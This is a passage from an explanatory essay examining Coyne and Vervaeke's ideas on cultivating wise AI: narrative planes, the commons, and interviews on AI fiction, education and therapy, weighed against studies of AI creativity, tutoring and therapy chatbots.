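He also distinguishes three planes on which a story works, each with its own mental process. The lowest plane holds literal actions, and its process is relevance realization. The middle plane holds models of how the world works, and its process is "resonance realization", which means grasping the changing things in the world that we need in order to make sense of it. The top plane holds lasting patterns of meaning. Coyne calls its process "reverence realization", an understanding that something is changing the way we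 create meaning. The middle plane looks a good deal like predictive processing, so the three levels in the AI book may be a revised version of this scheme, though this is a guess based on the resemblance.

The scheme suits Vervaeke's argument. Karaoguz identifies the crisis, where the character has to choose, as the critical point in a story, and a threshold is a crisis of this kind with humanity as the main character. However, the theory is far from a complete account of how machines could become wise. An editor can use the five elements to find out why a chapter is dull, but that does not show that a mind needs narrative to be wise, or that narrative would make a machine wise. Language models have already learned from an enormous number of stories. Coyne could say that the stories mean nothing to them because they have nothing at stake. This is plausible, but the explanation then depends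 on caring, and it is unclear what his third level adds.

### Why the commons

Coyne and Vervaeke address their book to the commons, and they do not want governments or companies to do the mentoring. Coyne describes the commons as a place where no one owns anything and where people keep to certain agreements, watch each other's children in the yard and help out in a snowstorm. He accepts that government is needed to keep everyone playing the same game and that markets let people trade fairly. But he thinks that over roughly the last 70 years each has become an arm of the other, and that people have forgotten the commons as a result.

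He sorts the public debate on AI in the same way. Those who expect doom want the state to stop the machines from ever existing, and those who expect riches want everyone to join the gold rush. He calls both views foolish. The pairing may be too neat, since a person can fear catastrophe and want nothing more drastic from the state than safety testing.

The reasons for distrusting state and market are clearer in Vervaeke's talks with Hall. Hall calls large institutions such as Google "egregores", meaning collective agents that nobody consciously designed and that are far more capable than any individual. On this view, superhuman intelligences that are not aligned with people already exist and are building AI, so in Coyne's terms the problem starts with AI's parents. Hall also thought that informal groups have most influence early in a technology's life, before institutions settle around it,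 as hobbyist computer clubs did before Microsoft and Apple. He warned in March 2023 that this period would probably be short. By his reasoning, much of the opportunity has now passed.

Hall and Vervaeke discussed two ways a commons might act. One was to form temporary groups, selected somewhat like juries, that would deal with an urgent problem and then dissolve. Vervaeke objected that people want status, influence and recognition, and that a group designed to disappear might frustrate all of these desires. Hall answered that people could find a deeper satisfaction in taking part in something sacred.

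The other was a plan Hall had heard from a friend, Peter Wang. AI companies had trained their models on copyrighted work, and the companies that owned the work were likely to sue. Neither side could be sure of winning, so both might prefer to settle. The terms could reward those who joined early so that the rest had to follow. Creators would receive a fair share, and the arrangement would teach the machines not to steal. Hall admitted that nobody had worked out the details.

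This proposal is sensible and the most concrete in any of these conversations, but it is hardly independent of the market and the state, because large companies would negotiate it out of fear of the courts. The moral lesson is also doubtful, since a model learns the same things from a licensed novel as from a pirated copy.

### What readers can do

Pageau's first objection on the panel was that greed drives the whole technology, whatever individuals want. He argued that each company hurries because the others do, and that warnings make no difference. His example was Elon Musk, who called AI extremely dangerous and then built his own. If Pageau is right, appealing to neighbours will not slow AI development.

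Vervaeke agreed about the forces but disagreed that no one was listening. He said that people inside AI companies, whom he could not name, were trying to interest their colleagues in a project on wise AI. He put the chance of success well below 70 percent but significantly above zero. He also said that foolish machines would cause their owners losses, and that nuclear weapons had frightened governments into accepting limits. When Schindler remarked that governments had kept improving the weapons anyway, Vervaeke cited the SALT arms treaty. These are reasonable grounds for some hope, but they rest on employees, investors and treaties, which belong to the market and the state rather than the commons.

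Ordinary readers get little guidance on what to do. In its description of Part One, on the AbeBooks listing *The Sane and Sensible, Big Picture “Commons” Sense View of AI*, the publisher urges them to "engage in a meaningful way". Vervaeke said in the launch video that he wanted people to understand the issue well enough to make their voices heard and help steer the culture. Coyne and Vervaeke planned to give their recommendations in Part Four, which has not appeared.

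Vervaeke gave a more definite answer on the panel. He said engineers could copy human intelligence because it develops in almost anyone who gets enough food, avoids serious trauma and grows up around people who talk. Wisdom is much rarer, so anyone who wants wise machines will need wiser people as examples and more wisdom in the text machines learn from. He therefore asks people to work on themselves first. This is decent advice whether or not machines ever become persons, and it fits the comparison with parents well. It will probably have little effect on AI, because companies choose what their models learn and how much weight each source gets. Pageau added that societies may be building these machines because they have been losing their wisdom, like the sorcerer's apprentice who starts the brooms without knowing why, and Vervaeke agreed.

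## What Coyne and Vervaeke said in interviews

Coyne and Vervaeke appeared on podcasts together four times within a year. The first appearance was on Vervaeke's show, *Voices with Vervaeke*, on 8 July 2023, about three weeks before Part One came out. They discussed the power of storytelling, Coyne's specialty.

On 5 February 2024, Coyne and Vervaeke were guests on the writer Meghan Daum's podcast *The Unspeakable*. The Unspeakeasy (2024), Daum's page for the episode, says they discussed how worried people should be about computers destroying civilization. They also wanted readers to think about how their own choices might push AI in a good or bad direction. Only paying subscribers could hear the second half.

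The interview with Keating followed on 24 March 2024 and covered the widest range of topics, including fiction, consciousness, education and therapy. On 1 July 2024 Mark Miller hosted Coyne and Vervaeke on *The Contemplative Science Podcast*, where they discussed deepfakes and the ethics of governing AI.

That seems to have been Coyne's last podcast appearance on the subject. From then until February 2026, Ivy.fm's index lists him only in episodes about writing and publishing. According to Podfriend, his company ended its own show, the *Story Grid Writing Podcast*, on 25 May 2023, a month after Vervaeke's essay, and the last few episodes were about *John Wick* and *Crazy Rich Asians*.

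Keating's show notes for Into the Impossible call both guests "extraordinarily bright minds in the field of artificial intelligence". That description is generous to Coyne, since the record the notes give for him lists only 374 books and more than $150 million in revenue. He speaks with more authority about stories than about AI.

### Can ChatGPT tell a story?

In the conversation transcribed at Petersonsphere, Coyne told Keating that ChatGPT was very good for checking propositions already in circulation but poor at the metaphors that connect the parts of a story. Keating had written his books before ChatGPT existed and thought they would look different if he wrote them now. Coyne agreed that they might have more footnotes and more concrete arguments. But he said Keating would still have had to work out the shape of the whole, because he could not get his point of view from the program.

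Coyne's use of ChatGPT to check the book is somewhat ironic, because Vervaeke himself says that language models make things up. A fact that ChatGPT confirms still needs to be checked elsewhere.

As an example of bad machine fiction, Coyne described a story that his son got from ChatGPT. Coyne used to tell his son about a character called "concrete boy", and when he suggested that his son write a story himself, the son tricked him by using ChatGPT. Coyne thought the result was pedestrian because the changes in it were all on the surface and nobody's mind or spirit changed. He attributed this to the machine not caring about the questions that stories address.

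One story, probably from a short prompt, is weak evidence. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran a much stricter test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They asked three leading AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate fifty award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. 159 readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which ones AI had written.

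When the models were given only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (below 1 favors the humans). Ordinary readers were more divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style. The extra training had removed clichés and other signs of machine writing.

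So Coyne was right about the chatbot he was using. But the fine-tuned model had no more of a body or a stake in the story than the ordinary one, so lack of caring can't explain the ordinary one's flat prose. Coyne could fairly answer that writing 450 words in someone else's style tests sentences, and that he thinks the hard part is the structure of the whole, which the experiment did not examine.

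### What a new idea requires

Keating asked whether a machine could have a "happiest thought", Einstein's phrase for his realization that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Coyne said it would first need a body, some form of consciousness and an umwelt, which is the world as a creature experiences it. He shares Vervaeke's view that minds are embodied, embedded in their surroundings, extended into tools and enacted through what they do. He allowed that language models already have some extension, since they draw on all of human language. But he thinks a machine would have to sense and feel, as well as think and act, to make something truly new.

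To show what he meant by novelty, Coyne pointed out that nobody in the universe had ever said what he was saying in quite the way he was saying it. The same is true of most of a language model's longer answers, so if novelty requires a body, it must involve more than new wording.

Vervaeke's answer to the same question suggests one. Einstein could judge that his thought was true and elegant and would be good for other people to think, and having it made his life more meaningful. Vervaeke thinks this takes a self, which even a fairly intelligent animal such as a cat or a dog probably lacks. This explains well why the thought made Einstein happy, but it is less convincing as an account of how anyone comes to have such a thought, given the proofs that AI systems have found.

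Keating then objected that nobody has defined consciousness. Vervaeke replied that definitions tend to come after a science is established, and that astronomers can define a planet only because of centuries of earlier work on what a physical body is. He distinguished what consciousness is from what it does, and said that researchers have to answer both questions together. He proposed that consciousness is a higher-order form of relevance realization for situations that are new, complex and poorly defined.

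Vervaeke supports this with reports from experienced meditators. Some describe remaining conscious without colors, sounds or a sense of self. They still have a sense of being here, of its being now, and of everything belonging together. He explains these as relevance in space, relevance in time and relevance to whatever problem a person is trying to solve.

He did not claim to have solved the hard problem of how there can be experience at all in a universe that seems otherwise unconscious. But he thinks his account would give people a better way to judge machines than gut feeling. They could ask whether a machine realizes relevance in difficult situations for itself. A capable AI agent already copes with many unfamiliar situations, so the verdict would depend on whether it does so for its own sake, which goes back to the argument about self-making bodies.

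### A new *Hobbit* every week

Coyne had doubts about machines as authors, but he was not pessimistic about fiction. Keating admitted that he used to read to his children and now has a program make up adventures with their names in them. The children enjoy the stories, but Keating finds them repetitive and "pre digested". Coyne told him not to feel guilty, and said that the places where he was getting bored were probably where he needed to invent something. Coyne sees clichés as way stations left over from mythology and thinks a good writer goes past them, which usually takes much longer than readers imagine.

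He dreams of AI helpers pushing people past the first trope that comes to mind, so that a new *Hobbit* or *Pride and Prejudice* appears every week, or even every day. This seems odd, since he had just criticized the same programs for superficial stories, but the two views are compatible if models, like many human critics, are better at spotting clichés than at avoiding them.

Doshi and Hauser tested something close to this in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). They had 293 people write very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories by people with access to AI ideas more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone. Keating's children may therefore get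 better bedtime stories, but the similarity counts against the weekly *Hobbit*, since a book of that kind stands out by being unlike everything else.

### Feedback in place of lectures

Keating joked that universities had hardly changed since the first one opened in Bologna in the eleventh century. He wondered why anyone should learn general relativity from him, since he had built a language model from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and found it reasonable.

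Coyne answered from his experience running a writing school. He said that an instructor can explain swimming, but nobody learns to swim without getting into the pool. Story Grid had therefore begun giving students a little instruction, asking them to try it and responding quickly. He contrasted this with a course in which the teacher waits 19 weeks, sets a final exam and never speaks to the student. He expected AI to give students reasonable feedback before they see the professor.

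His company, Story Grid, has since acted on that forecast. It sells a year-long course, at $195 a month or $1,960 a year, that includes an AI assistant trained on more than four million words of the company's teaching. Members can ask the assistant to analyze a scene at any hour. They also get weekly lessons from Coyne or his colleague Tim Grahl and monthly group calls. The listed benefits don't include individual critique from an editor, so the quick personal feedback Coyne praised presumably comes mostly from the AI. The course gives Coyne a small financial stake in AI, which he could fairly deny having in 2023.

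Whether such feedback helps depends a good deal on how the software gives it. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Some classes practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Practice scores rose by 48 percent with the ordinary chatbot and by 127 percent with the version that gave hints. On a later exam without any help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. The version with hints largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI. Coyne did say that AI feedback would need "the right kind of instruction and software". The experiment supports that condition more than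 it supports his optimism, because a student with a chatbot can easily avoid doing the work.

### What a teacher passes on

Vervaeke had a different answer to Keating. He said that universities have rarely had real sages on their stages, only people handing out propositions, and a machine can do that. What it can't yet do involves other kinds of knowing, and he distinguishes four in all:

- Propositional knowing is knowing that something is so, for example that cats are mammals.
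- Procedural knowing is knowing how to do something, such as swim.
- Perspectival knowing is knowing what a situation is like from where one stands. An experienced lifeguard looks at a crowded beach and one swimmer stands out.
- Participatory knowing comes from being a certain kind of creature or person. Someone who is becoming a scientist learns what that life asks of her by changing into a person who cares about evidence.

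Vervaeke's view that the fourth kind is important draws partly on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that people cannot reason their way through a transformative experience in advance, because the experience will change the values they are reasoning with. A student therefore needs someone who shows what the later self is like. After 30 years of teaching, Vervaeke said, he hears from people who took his courses 10 or 15 years ago. They have forgotten most of the facts, many of which are now obsolete, but they say he taught them how to think and how to care.

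Those letters are touching, and most people can probably name a teacher who affected them this way. But they come from the students who were moved enough to write, so we can't judge from them how often this happens.

Vervaeke's claim that current language models have none of the three non-propositional kinds of knowing is too strong. He told Keating that skills are powerful or not, rather than true or false. By that standard, an AI agent that writes a program, runs it and repairs it has a fairly powerful skill. The claim is more plausible for the other two kinds. A model can describe what it is like to fail at an experiment and try again, but it hasn't spent a career doing so while a student watched.

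### The wisdom famine

The neglect of these other kinds of knowing is also part of what Vervaeke calls the wisdom famine. To demonstrate it, he asks his students where they go for information, and they hold up their phones. When he asks where they go for knowledge, they suggest science or the university, with less confidence. When he asks where they go for wisdom, they fall anxiously silent.

He gives two causes, the first of which is the decline of religion. Because self-deception comes with intelligence, knowing about a fault, such as smoking, rarely cures it. Cultures responded by developing what he calls ecologies of practices, sets of exercises that correct and limit one another. Religious traditions provided these practices, but many people can no longer accept those traditions. Vervaeke told Keating that he was neither arguing for religion nor averse to it.

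His second cause is "propositional tyranny", which Premier Unbelievable's *The Meaning Crisis Explained…Is Modernity Killing Meaning?* summarizes as giving too much weight to facts and analysis and neglecting the kinds of knowing that connect people to reality, one another and themselves. The poet and priest Malcolm Guite, Vervaeke's fellow guest in that discussion, agreed and traced the problem to a modern split between mind and world.

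A silent lecture hall is weak evidence for this appealing diagnosis. Some of those students may well go to a grandmother, a friend or a priest for wisdom and not want to say so in front of their classmates. The word "famine" also implies that earlier generations had more wisdom. Vervaeke would need to show that religious societies not only had more exercises for cultivating wisdom but were also wiser in practice.

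He thinks the wisdom famine will make AI more dangerous long before any machine becomes a self. He warned Keating that deepfakes combined with language models would soon threaten people's sense of who they are, and that people lacked the skills and character to cope. The threat was real. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues were fakes. But wisdom is hard to develop, and a rule about calling back on a known number would have done more to prevent that sort of fraud.

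### Machines as therapists

Keating remembered typing ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist, into his Commodore 64. He thought ChatGPT was not enormously better at the job and asked whether that would change.

Vervaeke connected the question with storytelling. He said that Tolkien built a world and Jane Austen built selves, but these machines have neither a world nor a self. Therapy also deals with a self in a lived world. He mentioned his work with Garri Hovhannisyan, which explains the main dimensions of personality through relevance realization. Hovhannisyan was extending it to therapy to understand how people try to get a good grip on their world. Vervaeke thought a machine without such a grip of its own couldn't help with this. But he expected machines to take over much triage and initial diagnosis very soon, in general medicine as well as psychotherapy.

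He first said that these machines would not be capable of "good therapy", and a little later made the weaker claim that they would not be capable of its "deepest transformative kinds". Randomized trials are evidence against the first claim.

The best known of these is Heinz and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for the purpose, and 104 to a waiting list. Depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 after eight weeks. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with the chatbot. Participants used Therabot for more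 than six hours on average, and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

These effects are large and go well beyond triage. But comparing the chatbot with a waiting list makes it look more effective, since some of the benefit may have come from getting any attention at all. The comparison also doesn't show whether a human therapist would have done better.

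Spytska made that comparison in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (2025), a trial of 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in active war zones. One group used a chatbot called Friend every day, and the other saw a therapist for an hour three times a week. On one standard scale, anxiety fell by 30 percent with the chatbot and 45 percent with the therapists. On another, it fell by 35 and 50 percent. Spytska attributes the difference to the emotional depth and adaptability of human therapists. Vervaeke would welcome that explanation, but the trial did not isolate the cause, and three hours a week with a professional is far more care than most patients get.

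The two trials don't refute Vervaeke's narrower claim, largely because they didn't test it. They measured symptoms over weeks, not whether patients had seen through a long-standing self-deception or changed what they cared about, which is what he means by transformation. Those changes would be hard to measure in patients of human therapists too. Much ordinary therapy aims only to make people less anxious or depressed, and for those patients it may not matter much whether the therapist has a self.
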